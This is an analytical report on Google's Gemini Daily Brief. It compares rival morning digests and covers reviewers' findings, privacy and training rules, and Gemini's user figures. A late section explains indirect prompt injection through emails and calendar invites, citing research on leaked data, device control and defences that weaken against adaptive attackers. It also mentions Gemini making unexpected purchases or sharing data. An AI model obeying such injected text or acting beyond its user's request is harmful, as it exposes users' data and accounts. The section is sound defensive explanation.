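Samsung has since given users more control. It introduced custom cards on its newest folding phones and announced on 28 August that it was bringing them to test users of the Galaxy S26 (Samsung, 2026). Users pick weather, health or videos, describe what the card should contain, and choose the days and times it appears (SamMobile, 2026). Samsung limits how many cards a person can generate or edit each day.

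Samsung may soon compete with Daily Brief more directly. In November, *Samsung's upcoming Daily Briefing feature could take the hassle out* (Keverenge, 2026) reported a leak about One UI 9.5, the next version of Samsung's phone software. A feature called Daily Briefing would find payment notices, appointments and deadlines in emails and turn them into reminders inside Now Brief. Unlike the rest of Now Brief, it might require a subscription. *Now Brief in One UI 9.5 will remind you about important things* (Shaik, 2026) described a possible "Recall" card with flights, reservations and tickets from Gmail, roughly what Google Now offered in 2012. The same update removes two items from Now Brief, according to *Samsung Now Brief is losing two features with One UI 9.5* (Matei, 2026).

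### ChatGPT Pulse and scheduled tasks

OpenAI released ChatGPT Pulse on 25 September 2025 to subscribers on its expensive Pro plan. Each night, ChatGPT reviewed a person's past chats, saved memories and feedback, did some research, and prepared illustrated cards for the morning. Users could also connect Gmail and Google Calendar, but both were off by default, so Pulse was less about obligations than Daily Brief is. It might offer advice on growing tomatoes to someone who had asked about gardening, or suggest restaurants for a trip on a connected calendar.

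OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) acknowledged that users might get tips for a project they had already finished. It also reported that many college students in an early trial began to find Pulse useful only once they told ChatGPT what they wanted to see. OpenAI gave no numbers, but it had a commercial reason to claim instead that Pulse worked well without any effort from the user.

OpenAI had planned to offer Pulse to everyone, but in June 2026 it gave Pro users 14 days' notice that it was closing the feature. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse* explains that the company learned such features work best when they are personal, lead to action and let the user guide them. It directed people to scheduled tasks, in which ChatGPT carries out a user's written instruction at set times. One suggested instruction asks for a daily digest based on past chats and emails, so a subscriber could rebuild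 something close to Daily Brief.

This gives users much more control, but they have to think of using it. Bonifacic (2026), in *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks*, admitted never having thought to schedule a task in ChatGPT, although the feature already existed. Schwartz (2026) set up a morning briefing and, in *I asked ChatGPT to brief me every morning*, called it the first AI feature that felt like an assistant.

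On 25 August, OpenAI let free users have three active tasks, each running at most once a day. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* adds that Plus and Pro subscribers can have a task start when a new Gmail message arrives. That would solve the problem of a morning list that is soon out of date, but a person who gets 60 emails a day would need to write the instruction carefully to avoid an interruption for each one.

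### The products compared

| Product | Sources | Timing | User control | Price and availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Now (2012) | Searches, location, habits; later Gmail and other apps | Through the day | Swipe away unwanted cards | Free; Google dropped the name from 2015 |
| Daily Hub (2025) | Calendar, weather, some personal interests | Mainly the start of the day | Little | Came with the Pixel 10; withdrawn within days |
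| CC (2025) | Gmail, Calendar, Drive, the web | Every morning, by email | Reply with corrections or requests; rate the email | Waiting list in the US and Canada; became Daily Brief |
| Daily Brief (2026) | Gmail, Calendar, past Gemini chats, apparently Drive | Once each morning | Rate, complete, dismiss or chat about items | Free in the US since September 2026 |
| Now Brief (2025) | Mostly Samsung's own apps, plus weather, news and videos | Morning, commute and evening | Choose sources; write and schedule custom cards | Comes with supported Galaxy phones |
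| ChatGPT Pulse (2025) | Past chats, memories, news; optional Gmail and Calendar | Once each morning | Request topics the evening before; rate cards | ChatGPT Pro only; retired June 2026 |
| ChatGPT scheduled tasks | Whatever the user asks for and connects | Set by the user; on Plus and Pro, tasks can also react to new mail | Write and edit the instruction | Free for up to three active tasks; also on paid plans |

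Samsung and OpenAI have moved towards letting people say in advance what they want and when. Daily Brief still arrives at a fixed time and mainly lets users react to what they have received, although Google has been working on ways to customise it.

### What reviewers of Daily Brief found

Florence Ion's first brief contained several useful warnings, which she described in PCMag's *Gemini's Daily Brief Tries to Make a Strong Case* (2026). She had two Airbnb bookings for the same weekend, might be paying twice for YouTube Premium, and had forgotten that Mint Mobile, her phone company, was about to renew her annual plan. The Airbnb warning is the most impressive, because neither email would have looked wrong by itself. But the brief also suggested that she go back to learning to DJ, a hobby she had given up within weeks. Ion had seen only one brief and said it was too early to know whether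 she needed the feature.

Nicholas Sutrich, who generally ignores AI summaries, was more enthusiastic. In Android Central's *I finally found a Gemini feature I love*, he says Daily Brief changed his morning routine and made him feel more organised. It appeared among his notifications without any setup. Sutrich does not say how long he had used it or name anything he would have missed without it. His review is good evidence that someone sceptical of AI can enjoy reading the brief, but weaker evidence that the brief catches important things.

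Android Authority's tester had almost the opposite experience. Over a few days, Daily Brief kept listing emails the tester had deliberately ignored, such as requests to review sign-ins. It suggested exploring the features of a Motorola phone the tester was reviewing two days in a row, and repeatedly recommended finding more uses for Gemini. *I wanted Gemini Daily Brief to be great* concludes that even Now Brief is better, because its layout makes sense and it is available as a widget. The tester also missed Daily Hub, which had detected that a bowling season was about to start and suggested videos and apps for keeping score.

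In Creative Collaboration's *Gemini's Daily Brief replaced my morning routine* (2026), a stand-up comedian who had used Daily Brief for a few weeks found it mostly accurate. It helped with scheduling conflicts and emails that needed a follow-up, and reminded the comedian to finish the review. But it sometimes gave the wrong source for an item or attached an address to the wrong place, and once it confused the company that had hired the comedian to host an event with the company that owned the venue. The comedian knew the facts and could ignore the mistakes, but an assistant relying on the brief to handle the booking might have written to the wrong company.

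Zach Laidlaw's opinion of Daily Brief changed over more than a week of use. In The Blaze's *Google's new daily helper knows all about you* (2026), he writes that the first brief reminded him to collect a colleague's answers for an article he was writing, and that the next few were also useful. Then the briefs became nearly empty, apart from suggestions to research articles he had already handed in. The following week, one reminded him about a paint recycling event he had forgotten. He concluded that Daily Brief is "sometimes" useful.

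The Droid Life writer has the longest experience, having started with CC at the beginning of 2026 and still reading the brief every day in September. Most people give up on a digest that wastes their time well before eight months, so this is stronger evidence than praise from the first week. Still, the Droid Life article describes no specific success or mistake, and a writer who called CC "awesome" early on is not a typical user.

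### Why the results differ

Laidlaw gives the clearest explanation. He writes in Google Docs but sends most of his finished articles to his editor through another company's messaging service, so Gemini had data showing that he had started an article but not that he had submitted it. If he had used email, the brief would probably have reflected the submission.

The same explanation fits several of the other misses. Ion's chats with Gemini recorded her interest in DJing, but she had no reason to tell Gemini when she lost interest. OpenAI's warning about tips for finished projects describes the same problem. People leave written records when they start something, because they search, ask questions and make plans, but they often finish or give up without writing anything down. A digest based on those records will tend to bring up old projects unless it treats a long silence as a sign that the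 person has moved on.

The contents of the inbox matter too. Airbnb bookings and automatic renewals come with dates and prices, which makes them easy to find and worth knowing about. Android Authority's reviewer, who tests phones for a living, gets a lot of security alerts and introductory emails from manufacturers. These look like tasks because they contain requests to review or try something, but the reviewer had no intention of doing any of it. Most people receive fewer such messages, so Daily Brief may work better for them than the review suggests.

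The reviewers' briefs may also have drawn on different sources. Google's descriptions are inconsistent about whether the brief uses Drive, but the comedian received information that could only have come from Docs or Sheets, and Laidlaw's brief mentioned a document he was writing. Laidlaw also believed that it had used his Chrome browsing history, though his searches or earlier chats could have revealed the same interests. Gemini has far more to work with when someone plans their life in Google Docs rather than in a paper diary.

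Feedback could have changed some of these results. The students who tried Pulse found it more useful after they gave it instructions. A few "Not helpful" ratings might have removed the sign-in alerts from the Android Authority tester's brief, but the tester doesn't mention giving any. However, a few days of irrelevant reminders are enough to make many people stop opening the brief, so they never correct it.

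The recommendations to use Gemini more are harder to excuse as a lack of information. They may have come from Google's promotional emails in the tester's inbox, or from the part of the brief that suggests next steps. In a milder case, Ion wrote that her brief did little to revive her interest in DJing but made her want to keep checking in with Gemini. Google benefits when people spend more time in its app, but someone with a busy morning may be better off with a list that takes one minute to read. OpenAI at least designed Pulse to end with "That's all for today".

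### Time saved and messages missed

None of these reviewers timed their mornings with and without Daily Brief, or went back through their inbox to count the important messages it had left out. Reviews will tend to contain more complaints about clutter than about omissions, even if omissions do more harm, because reviewers can see irrelevant items on the screen but won't notice missing ones until something goes wrong.

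A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose someone spends ten minutes on their inbox each morning and could read the brief in two. If they read only the brief, they save 40 minutes over a five-day week. Suppose they also receive three important messages a day, or 15 a week. If the brief includes 95% of them, they miss three messages every four weeks, and they still save time overall if each missed message loses them less than about 53 minutes on average. If the brief includes only 80%, they miss three every week, and the limit falls to about 13 minutes. Missing a lunch invitation might lose them no time, but dealing with a late tax payment could take longer than the time the brief saves over several months.

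Most people will probably still read their inbox later in the day. For them, a miss usually causes only a delay, but the brief adds two minutes instead of saving eight. The benefit then has to come from being reminded of things already in their inbox or calendar, such as Ion's phone plan or Laidlaw's paint cans. The comedian used the brief this way, which is safer when a digest's error rate is unknown.

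A good trial would give the brief to a random half of the volunteers for a couple of months. It would record how long each half spent on email, how many deadlines they missed, and whether those with the brief were still opening it at the end. To find omissions, volunteers could mark the messages that had turned out to matter, and researchers could check how many had appeared in that morning's brief. The trial should include people who work mostly in Slack or WhatsApp, since an average based on heavy Gmail users would be of little use to them.

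### Pichai's claim that users "love" it

On 22 July 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that "Users love new agentic features like Daily Brief" and Gemini Spark (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). He gave no figures for Daily Brief, though he did for other new features. He said that more than 140 million people had used Ask YouTube on video pages in June, and that the number of people making videos in the Gemini app each day had risen 40% since Omni launched.

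Google could have had innocent reasons for leaving out a figure. Daily Brief was two months old and, as The Next Web's *Gemini gets a morning routine, a new look, and an AI agent* (2026) had reported at launch, available only to paying subscribers in the US. Even a very popular feature would have had a small total compared with YouTube's. But Google could have given a percentage instead, such as the share of subscribers who opened their brief at least three times a week. Without one, "love" could describe the views of most subscribers or of only a few thousand.

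Google's later decisions are slightly better evidence. It made Daily Brief free in September and has kept working on it. Gangwar also reported signs that Google might put the brief on Android's lock screen, where Samsung already has Now Brief. Google withdrew Daily Hub within days, so it would be unlikely to expand its successor if subscribers were ignoring it. But Google may have dropped the charge because too few people thought the brief was worth paying for, or because it wanted more people to connect their mail to Gemini.

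## What it means to let Gemini read mail and calendar

Daily Brief has been free in the US since September, but people still have to let Gemini read their mail to get the morning list. The same settings also allow Google to store material taken from the mail, show some of it to human reviewers and use it to train models.

### How a user comes to receive a brief

Apart from the rules on age and account type, Google's help pages list four settings that have to be on:

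- Keep Activity, which saves a person's Gemini chats to their account
- "Smart features in other Google products", a setting that lets Google use Workspace data outside Workspace
- Google Workspace, in Gemini's list of connected apps
- Memory

ZDNet found Gmail's smart features on by default in three accounts, two of them new, according to BGR's *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models*. But users have to connect Workspace to Gemini themselves. When Google introduced Personal Intelligence in January, it showed eligible people a card that let them connect every app, choose some or connect none. Google also reset earlier connections to Workspace and Photos, so permissions people had given an older version of Gemini did not carry over.

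The card was a clear request for consent to Personal Intelligence, but it appeared four months before Daily Brief existed. If Google counts that consent as opting in, the brief can start automatically, as the help page says.

Reviewers' experiences fit this reading. Android Central's writer got a brief without any setup, presumably because his settings were already on. PCMag's reviewer, whose article Blizine (2026) reposted, called the setup "intense" and described requests for access to Gmail, Keep, Photos and YouTube.

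Someone who connected Gmail in January to get better answers agreed to something narrower than a nightly reading of their mail. Google said then that Gemini would use Personal Intelligence only when it would help with a response, Fortune (2026) reported. From May, Gemini could go through their mail every night, even if they hadn't asked it anything for a week. Google could have removed the doubt about consent by asking them on screen before the first brief, but its help page doesn't mention such a question.

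The Workspace switch covers Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Keep, Tasks, Chat and Meet, so a person who only wants appointment reminders has to give Gemini access to all of them.

### What Google keeps, and for how long

The periods below come from Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the answers published with it, which Google last updated in August.

| Material | How long Google keeps it |
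|---|---|
| Chats and other activity, with Keep Activity on | 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Chats that a human has reviewed | Up to 3 years, even if the user deletes the original |
| Temporary chats, and chats with Keep Activity off | 72 hours |
| Reviewed feedback and the conversations attached to it | Up to 3 years |
| Records of how often someone uses Gemini | Until the person deletes their Google account |

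Gemini loses access to Workspace when Keep Activity is off, so people who want a Daily Brief can't choose the 72-hour period for all their chats. They can still use temporary chats for subjects they don't want on record.

The notice has separate sections on Spark, Live and shopping, but none on Daily Brief. Its list of collected data includes text that Gemini generates, "personalized insights" and information from connected apps, so the general rules probably apply to briefs. A chat about an item in the brief goes into the user's activity, but it is less clear whether an unopened brief does too.

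If Ruth, the translator in the earlier example, asks Gemini Live to read her daily brief aloud, Google also saves a transcript and may use it to improve its models. Google does not use the audio recording for that purpose unless she allows it.

### Human review and training

In November 2025, a widely shared post on X claimed that Gmail had automatically opted people in to having their private messages used to train AI. Google denied it. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, which Google published in January, gives the example of a user who asks for the licence plate number of a minivan. Google said it trains its models to find the number when someone asks, not to learn it, and that it filters out or obscures personal data in prompts and responses before training on them.

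Google says it does not train its models *directly* on a user's Gmail inbox. According to its *About personalization with Connected Apps*, it does train on summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini draws from emails while helping the user. When an email is short or especially relevant, "the summary may just be the email". Thurrott's *Google Delivers Personal Intelligence in Gemini (Mostly) Worldwide* oversimplifies this by stating that Google doesn't train the models with people's Gmail or Photos.

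Ruth's client emailed to ask whether she could take a job by noon. A summary of the email would be about as long as the email itself, so the whole message could end up in Google's training data. Google says it first takes steps to reduce the personal information, or uses methods such as differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. It does not say how much personal information remains afterward.

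Google says this training includes the "responses and suggestions" that Gemini gives. A brief consists largely of suggestions, so users have reason to assume that it can become training material. This is less clear from the same page's statement that training follows when people "interact with Gemini", because Gemini writes the brief while they are asleep.

Human reviewers see a subset of the same summaries and excerpts. They judge whether Gemini's responses were inaccurate, harmful or of low quality, and suggest better ones. Google separates the material from the user's account and reduces the personal details before outside contractors see it. Google still asks people not to connect an app containing confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Most people's mail includes bank notices and medical appointments, so this advice, taken literally, rules out connecting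 most inboxes.

Ratings can also have effects beyond the user's own brief. Google's privacy notice lists feedback among the data it uses to improve its services, including the models behind them. Its page on connected apps says that when a user has submitted feedback, reviewers may look at some of the user's Gmail inbox. Google doesn't say whether tapping "Not helpful" under an item in the brief counts as feedback. It should clarify this, because few people would expect that tap to let a reviewer read their mail.

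The rules are stricter for the Gemini features inside Gmail and Calendar. In *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet*, Google promises not to train on people's content or store their prompts from these features without permission. The same email can therefore fall under different rules depending on whether someone asks for a summary in Gmail or in the Gemini app. This difference probably explains some of the confusion over whether "Gemini trains on Gmail."

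### Disconnecting a source and deleting data

On a computer, users can turn off Daily Brief by opening "Settings and help" and choosing Personal Intelligence, but this doesn't disconnect their mail from Gemini.

| Action | What it stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off Daily Brief | The morning list | Gemini's access to Workspace |
| Disconnect Workspace | Gemini's access to mail and calendar, and so the brief | Anything from them already in Gemini activity |
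| Delete Gemini activity | Later use of that activity for training | The emails, and any copies that people have reviewed |
| Turn off Keep Activity | Training on future chats, and access to Workspace | Earlier activity |
| Delete an email from Gmail | Gemini's use of the email, possibly days later | Anything from it already in Gemini activity |

To stop Gemini from using information it found in an email, users have to delete every chat that mentions the information and disconnect Workspace. Otherwise, Gemini can still retrieve it from an old chat or from the email itself.

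Users can't delete the copies that reviewers have seen, because Google has already separated those from their accounts. Turning Keep Activity back on restores Gemini's access to every app that was connected before. Someone who turned it off to protect their mail, then turned it on months later to save a chat, would also reconnect their inbox.

### The October 2026 change on advertising

Google used to state in its privacy policy, without exceptions, that it did not show personalised ads based on content from Gmail, Drive or Photos. The 16 October version added an exception for people who choose to make that data available to other Google services that support personalised ads. Ghedin (2026) quotes both versions in *Blink and you missed it* and calls the new wording vague, "probably on purpose".

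The change mainly concerns Search. *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes its effect on AI Mode, the part of Search that answers questions in conversation. If someone asks about a hotel booking, Search may read the confirmation email to suggest things to do nearby, and information from the email may also affect the ads. An earlier article in Fast Company Middle East pointed out that Google's statements did not rule this out.

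Google replied that connecting apps is entirely optional and that ads will not be based directly on the inbox. *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (anoni.net community, 2026) notes that this assurance again depends heavily on the word "directly". According to Google's help page for Search, Google may use summaries, excerpts and inferences drawn from mail to show ads, but it gives advertisers no access to the inbox and does not personalise ads by sensitive categories such as health or religion. By 1 November, the anoni.net community had found no public response from a data protection authority or advocacy group.

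For now, the exception does not seem to apply to people who have connected their mail only to the Gemini app. Google says in its August notice that it does not use Gemini chats to show ads and will tell users clearly if that changes. Ghedin reads the new policy more broadly and thinks anything shared with Gemini could also affect ads. The policy mentions both Search and Gemini as services that may read connected data, but names only Search as using it for ads.

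Search has its own connection to Workspace, which users manage in their Google account under "Search Services Personalization". In *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos*, Sood (2026) explains how to disconnect it and warns that data already saved in Search's history may remain. Daily Brief users who object to the ads may want to check this setting as well as the one in Gemini.

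### Work, school and children's accounts

Google's help page doesn't explain why Daily Brief excludes work, school and under-18 accounts. Work and school accounts are probably excluded because the employer or school is Google's customer and has its own data agreement. Google (2026) publishes separate privacy terms for business, education and public-sector customers. An employee who connected a work inbox under the consumer terms would give up protections that the employer had arranged.

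These exclusions apply to the account that receives the brief, not to the information in it. Ruth is self-employed and uses a personal account, so her clients' documents fall under Google's consumer rules. If a client writes from a company account, the company's agreement with Google probably doesn't govern the copy in Ruth's inbox. Her daughter is too young to have her own brief, but Ruth's brief includes the school's emails about her. Google suggests that parents use Daily Brief to manage school communications.

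### The position in Europe

Europeans can't get Daily Brief, and most also lack Personal Intelligence, the feature it runs on. Google extended Personal Intelligence to subscribers around the world in April 2026 but left out the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK. Users in the EEA have a limited form of Memory that does not draw on Gmail, Photos or search history, according to Particle.news' *Google Rolls Out Gemini ‘Memories’ in Germany and the EEA*.

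According to the same summary, Memory is on by default there. This is puzzling because Google cites consent in its privacy notice as the legal basis for Memory under EU and UK law, and EU law normally requires people to consent by an active choice. Google may ask for permission in a way the summary doesn't mention, or it may have changed the setting since.

When Google released Spark, its background agent, in more than 160 countries in July, it also left out the EEA, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria without giving a reason (The Next Web, *Google adds three features to its AI plans, and keeps a fourth*, 2026). Google now calls the feature Tasks. On 3 December, *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait* (Simons, 2026) reported that Google had added 184 markets, none of them in Europe, and that a representative said the company was working on European availability.

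Privacy law is an obvious possible cause, and competition law is another. On 16 July, the European Commission ordered Google to give rival AI services the same access to Android features that Gemini has, according to MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026). The Next Web gives the deadline as July 2027. Google might delay a new feature to avoid opening it to rivals. Without an explanation from Google, it is hard to tell which reason matters more.

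### The people who wrote the emails

Letting Gemini read an inbox also gives it access to other people's information. The friend who sent Ruth holiday photos did not agree to let Gemini read the message, and probably doesn't know that it can. Google says it uses connected data to build insights about a user's relationships and the "people in your world". In the US, Ultra subscribers can also connect their contacts, including phone numbers, addresses and birthdays.

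In its notice, Google acknowledges that Gemini processes other people's personal data when, for example, a user asks for a summary of someone's email. Under EU and UK law, Google treats this as a legitimate interest, a legal basis that does not require the other person's consent. People in the EU may have the right to object, but senders can hardly do so if they don't know Gemini is processing their data. Google tells users to get permission before recording people in a Live chat but gives no similar advice about connecting an inbox, and Ruth could not reasonably be expected to write to everyone who has ever emailed her.

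Email providers have long scanned messages for spam and viruses without asking the senders, so some automated reading is normal. Unlike most spam filters, Gemini can produce a note about the sender's plans that Google can keep for 18 months and a reviewer may read. The practical remedy would be for Google to keep material from other people's emails out of training, even when the recipient has agreed to other training use.

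A California lawsuit touched on this question but did not settle it. Two Google users filed *Thele v. Google*, a proposed class action, in November 2025. They alleged that around 10 October, Google had turned on Gemini features in Gmail, Chat and Meet for everyone, after previously asking people to opt in. The laws they relied on include the federal Stored Communications Act and the California Invasion of Privacy Act, according to *Google Hit with Data Privacy Lawsuit After ‘Secretly’ Turning On Gemini AI*. The California law bans recording confidential communications unless everyone involved consents, as California Insider's *Google Sued for Allegedly Using Gemini AI Tool* explains.

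On 7 July 2026, Judge Noel Wise dismissed the case because the two users had not shown that Gemini had harmed them (Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026)). They had described what Gemini could do with their messages, but according to Inside Class Actions, they needed to allege facts showing that it had accessed or used those messages. The judge allowed them to file a revised complaint (MLex's *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge* (2026)).

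The dismissal therefore doesn't establish that turning such features on by default is lawful. It also concerned Gemini inside Gmail, not the Gemini app. A Daily Brief user could easily show that Gemini had read their mail, since the brief names its sources, but would struggle to argue that they hadn't agreed to it. Someone who had emailed that user could easily argue that they hadn't agreed, but would struggle to show that Gemini had read their emails.

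### Prompt injection

A hostile sender may be able to influence what Gemini does through prompt injection, which means wording a message so that the assistant treats part of it as an instruction. Anyone who knows a person's address can email them, and strangers can often send calendar invitations too. The attack is possible because a language model receives the user's request and the message together as text, and it sometimes fails to distinguish instructions it should follow from content it should only report.

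Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need*, tested attacks on Google's assistants delivered through emails, calendar invitations and shared documents. They demonstrated 14 scenarios, with results ranging from spam and leaked data to control of home devices. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical. After Google introduced defences in response, they judged that the risk could fall to between very low and medium.

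These are the researchers' ratings of how likely and how serious each threat was. The 73% is not the share of attacks that succeed, and the ratings don't show how often ordinary users faced such attacks. The work also predates Daily Brief and the models the app now uses.

Google uses several defences together, so that one can catch an attack that another misses. In 2025, it described filtering incoming content for hostile instructions, reminding the model to stay on the user's task, removing suspicious links, and asking the user to confirm risky actions. It also trains the models on examples of attacks.

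How well such defences work depends heavily on the test. Shi, Lin, Song and colleagues (2025), in Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, found that some defences did well against a fixed set of attacks but much worse when the attacker could adapt to them. A low success rate for older attacks is therefore weak evidence of protection against someone who has studied the current defences. Training on attacks made Gemini more resistant but not immune. They also warned that a more capable model is not necessarily safer, so the move to Gemini 4 is not by itself evidence of better protection.

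The possible harm depends on what the assistant can do. If a hostile email affects a system that only writes a digest, the digest may include a false item or omit a real one, which can still hurt someone. A scam is often easy to recognise in the inbox by the sender's odd address, but in a brief, Gemini restates the message in its own words and puts the source behind a menu. Ruth should open the original before she pays a bill or calls a number she has seen only in her brief. A false item does nothing until she acts on it, so she has a chance to notice the error first.

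A system that can also send, delete or buy things may cause harm before anyone checks what it did. Google warns in its privacy notice that Gemini can make purchases or share data with third parties unexpectedly, and tells users to supervise it closely. Spark's remote browser can also hold the cookies that keep a person signed in to other websites, so a mistake could affect accounts outside Google. Spark is designed to ask before it spends money or sends an email, but this protects people only if they read the request carefully.

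Daily Brief is closer to the safer kind of system, but it is part of an app that can do much more. A user can go from an item in the brief to a chat, and Gemini Live can delete Gmail messages on request. Google doesn't say in its help pages whether the process that writes the brief overnight has access to any of these tools. The safest design would let it read mail and write the list, with no way to send anything to anyone but the user.

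## What the figures of 900 million users and sevenfold growth measure

When Google released the redesign, it put the app's audience at more than 900 million people a month. Sundar Pichai also spoke of sevenfold growth that day, and it is easy to assume that he meant the number of users. In fact, that number had slightly more than doubled. Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, gave three separate growth figures:

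| Measure | May 2025 | May 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users of the Gemini app | 400 million | Over 900 million | About 2.25 times |
| Daily requests to the Gemini app | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Over 7 times |
| Tokens processed each month across Google's products | About 480 trillion | Over 3.2 quadrillion | About 6.7 times, which Google rounded to 7 |

### Requests per user

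Requests grew sevenfold and monthly users grew 2.25-fold, so requests per monthly user grew about 3.1-fold. If the average user made ten requests a month in May 2025, they made about 31 a year later. Google has not published the number of requests for either year, so the ten is hypothetical.

In July 2026, Pichai told investors that daily users had tripled in a year, while monthly users had about doubled, so people were using the app on more days. They also seem to have made more requests on each of those days, since requests grew faster than daily users. Google has not said how many daily users there are. The last public count, from a slide shown in an antitrust case, was 35 million in March 2025, or 10% of monthly users, according to Schoon's *Gemini has 350 million monthly users, Google reveals in court hearing*. If the share was still 10% in July 2025, it had risen to about 14% a year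 later, or roughly 135 million people a day.

Much of the growth in requests came in one quarter. In October 2025, Pichai (2025) said that queries to the app had tripled since the previous quarter. If "queries" and "requests" mean the same thing, requests grew about 2.3 times over the rest of the year. The tripling coincided with the release of Google's image model, Nano Banana, which Google credited with bringing in 23 million new users, according to Li (2025).

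Image generation is a likely cause of some of the heavier use. By August 2026, the app was making more than 150 million images a day, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). That is an average of about four and a half images per user each month, and people often ask for several changes to a picture.

Better models probably helped too. In *Q4 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) reported "significantly higher engagement per user", especially since the launch of Gemini 3. Phones that moved from Google Assistant to Gemini may have added many short requests, since someone who sets timers and switches on lights by voice can make ten a day. Scheduled requests, which the app sends without the user typing anything, would also raise the total if Google counts them.

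Google has not said how much each of these contributed, or what it counts as one request. Americans sent Gemini an average of 4.6 prompts per conversation in March 2026, according to *How AI Is Reshaping the Consumer Journey and Business Decisions* (2026), a report by the audience measurement company Comscore. The total therefore depends heavily on whether Google counts prompts or conversations.

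The average is also a poor measure of a typical user's activity. If ten people each make ten requests a month, and one of them increases to 220 while the others change nothing, requests per person rise 3.1-fold.

### Tokens are not users

Tokens are the small units into which a model divides text, images and sound. The total of 3.2 quadrillion tokens covers all of Google's products, including the AI summaries in Search, which had more than 2.5 billion monthly users.

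The total also appears to include other companies' use of Google's models. Pichai said developers were sending about 19 billion tokens a minute through Google's paid APIs. That is about 820 trillion a month, or a quarter of the total, and much of it is unrelated to the Gemini app.

A company can also process more tokens without gaining users, because a model that reasons at length before it answers may use many times more tokens on the same question than one that answers immediately. The matching growth in tokens and in the app's requests, both about sevenfold, is a coincidence. In the year before, monthly tokens had grown about fiftyfold, from 9.7 trillion.

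### From 90 million to a billion

Google has published monthly user numbers irregularly, mostly when reporting results to investors. The July 2025 figure comes from one of those reports.

| Date | Monthly users | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 90 million | Court slide, reported by Schoon |
| March 2025 | 350 million | The same slide |
| May 2025 | 400 million | Pichai, looking back at I/O 2026 |
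| July 2025 | Over 450 million | Alphabet's second-quarter results |
| October 2025 | Over 650 million | Pichai, third-quarter results |
| February 2026 | Over 750 million | Pichai, fourth-quarter results |
| May 2026 | Over 900 million | Pichai, at I/O 2026 |
| July 2026 | 950 million | Pichai, second-quarter results |
| August 2026 | Over 1 billion | Google |

There is no figure for April 2026, when Pichai (2026), in *Q1 2026 earnings call*, said only that the quarter was the best yet for Google's consumer AI subscriptions. In its October 2026 results, Google repeated "1B+" without a more exact number and, as Rijo pointed out, gave no figures for daily use, paying AI subscribers or the app's revenue.

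Most of these numbers are round thresholds that Google had passed, so the differences between them are approximate. The app probably did not gain 50 million users in the three weeks between the July and August announcements. The July figure may have been rounded down or may describe an earlier month.

### How Google counts a monthly user

Google has not explained what it counts as a monthly active user, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google’s Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). The term usually means someone who used a product at least once in a month, but each company decides what counts as use.

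When the court slide appeared in 2025, Schoon could not tell whether its figure included people who used Gemini inside Gmail or Google Docs. Li, a journalist who follows Google closely, thought the 650 million users reported that October should cover only the separate app on Android, iOS and the web. This is the natural reading of "Gemini app", but it is Li's inference and does not come from Google.

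Even for the separate app, several cases are unclear:

- Someone holds down their phone's power button too long, opens Gemini by accident and closes it.
- A driver asks for directions by voice and thinks they are talking to Google Assistant.
- One person uses Gemini with a personal account and a work account.

Google called its August total "people", but if it counts accounts, the last case adds two users.

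The growth figures probably include people who never chose to try a chatbot. Gemini has been replacing Assistant, so the Gemini app now handles their requests when they ask their phone for something. SiliconANGLE concluded that a "meaningful share" of the billion users had come through a default setting rather than a deliberate download. It also reported that Assistant was due to shut down on Android phones and watches in September 2026, which would move its remaining users to Gemini. Google has not said how many users came this way.

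In its August post, Google reported more than 100 million active users on iOS, about a tenth of the total, although iPhones make up considerably more than a tenth of the world's smartphones. Gemini therefore seems to be much more widely used on phones where it is the default. But iPhone owners can also use Gemini in a browser, and Google may not include those who do in the iOS figure.

The figure of 900 million users can still be accurate, because someone who sets a timer with Gemini has used Gemini. But that person may never have seen a generated layout or typed a question into the redesigned text box.

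### Comparing Gemini with ChatGPT

OpenAI usually reports weekly users and Google reports monthly ones. An app might have 40 users who open it every day and 60 who open it only once a month. It would then have 100 monthly users, but on average only 54 weekly users (the 40 regulars and about 14 of the others) and 42 daily users. The company could truthfully publish any of these numbers, but the monthly one would make the app look most popular.

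ChatGPT had 900 million *weekly* users in late February 2026, according to CTV News, nearly three months before Google announced 900 million *monthly* users for Gemini. In August, Google and OpenAI each announced a billion users. OpenAI again counted weekly users, as it states in *A milestone in expanding access to AI*.

| Date | Gemini | ChatGPT | Same period? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 350 million monthly | About 600 million monthly | Yes |
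| End of May 2026 | 662 million monthly | Over 1.1 billion monthly | Yes |
| Late July 2026 | 950 million monthly | Nearly 1 billion weekly | No |
| August 2026 | Over 1 billion monthly | Over 1 billion weekly | No |

The March 2025 figures come from Google's evidence in the antitrust case, as The Jerusalem Post reported, so the ChatGPT figure is a competitor's estimate. The May 2026 figures are estimates by Sensor Tower, which tracks app use, reported in InternetUA's *Частка ChatGPT на ринку ШІ вперше опустилася нижче 50%* (2026). The Information reported the late July figure for ChatGPT.

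Commentators sometimes cite user counts without saying whether they are weekly or monthly. Economic Liberties' *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* describes Gemini's 950 million monthly users as "nearly matching ChatGPT's 1 billion". A small gap supports the group's case for stricter measures against Google. But if the 1 billion was a weekly count, ChatGPT's monthly total was higher and the gap was wider than the group suggested.

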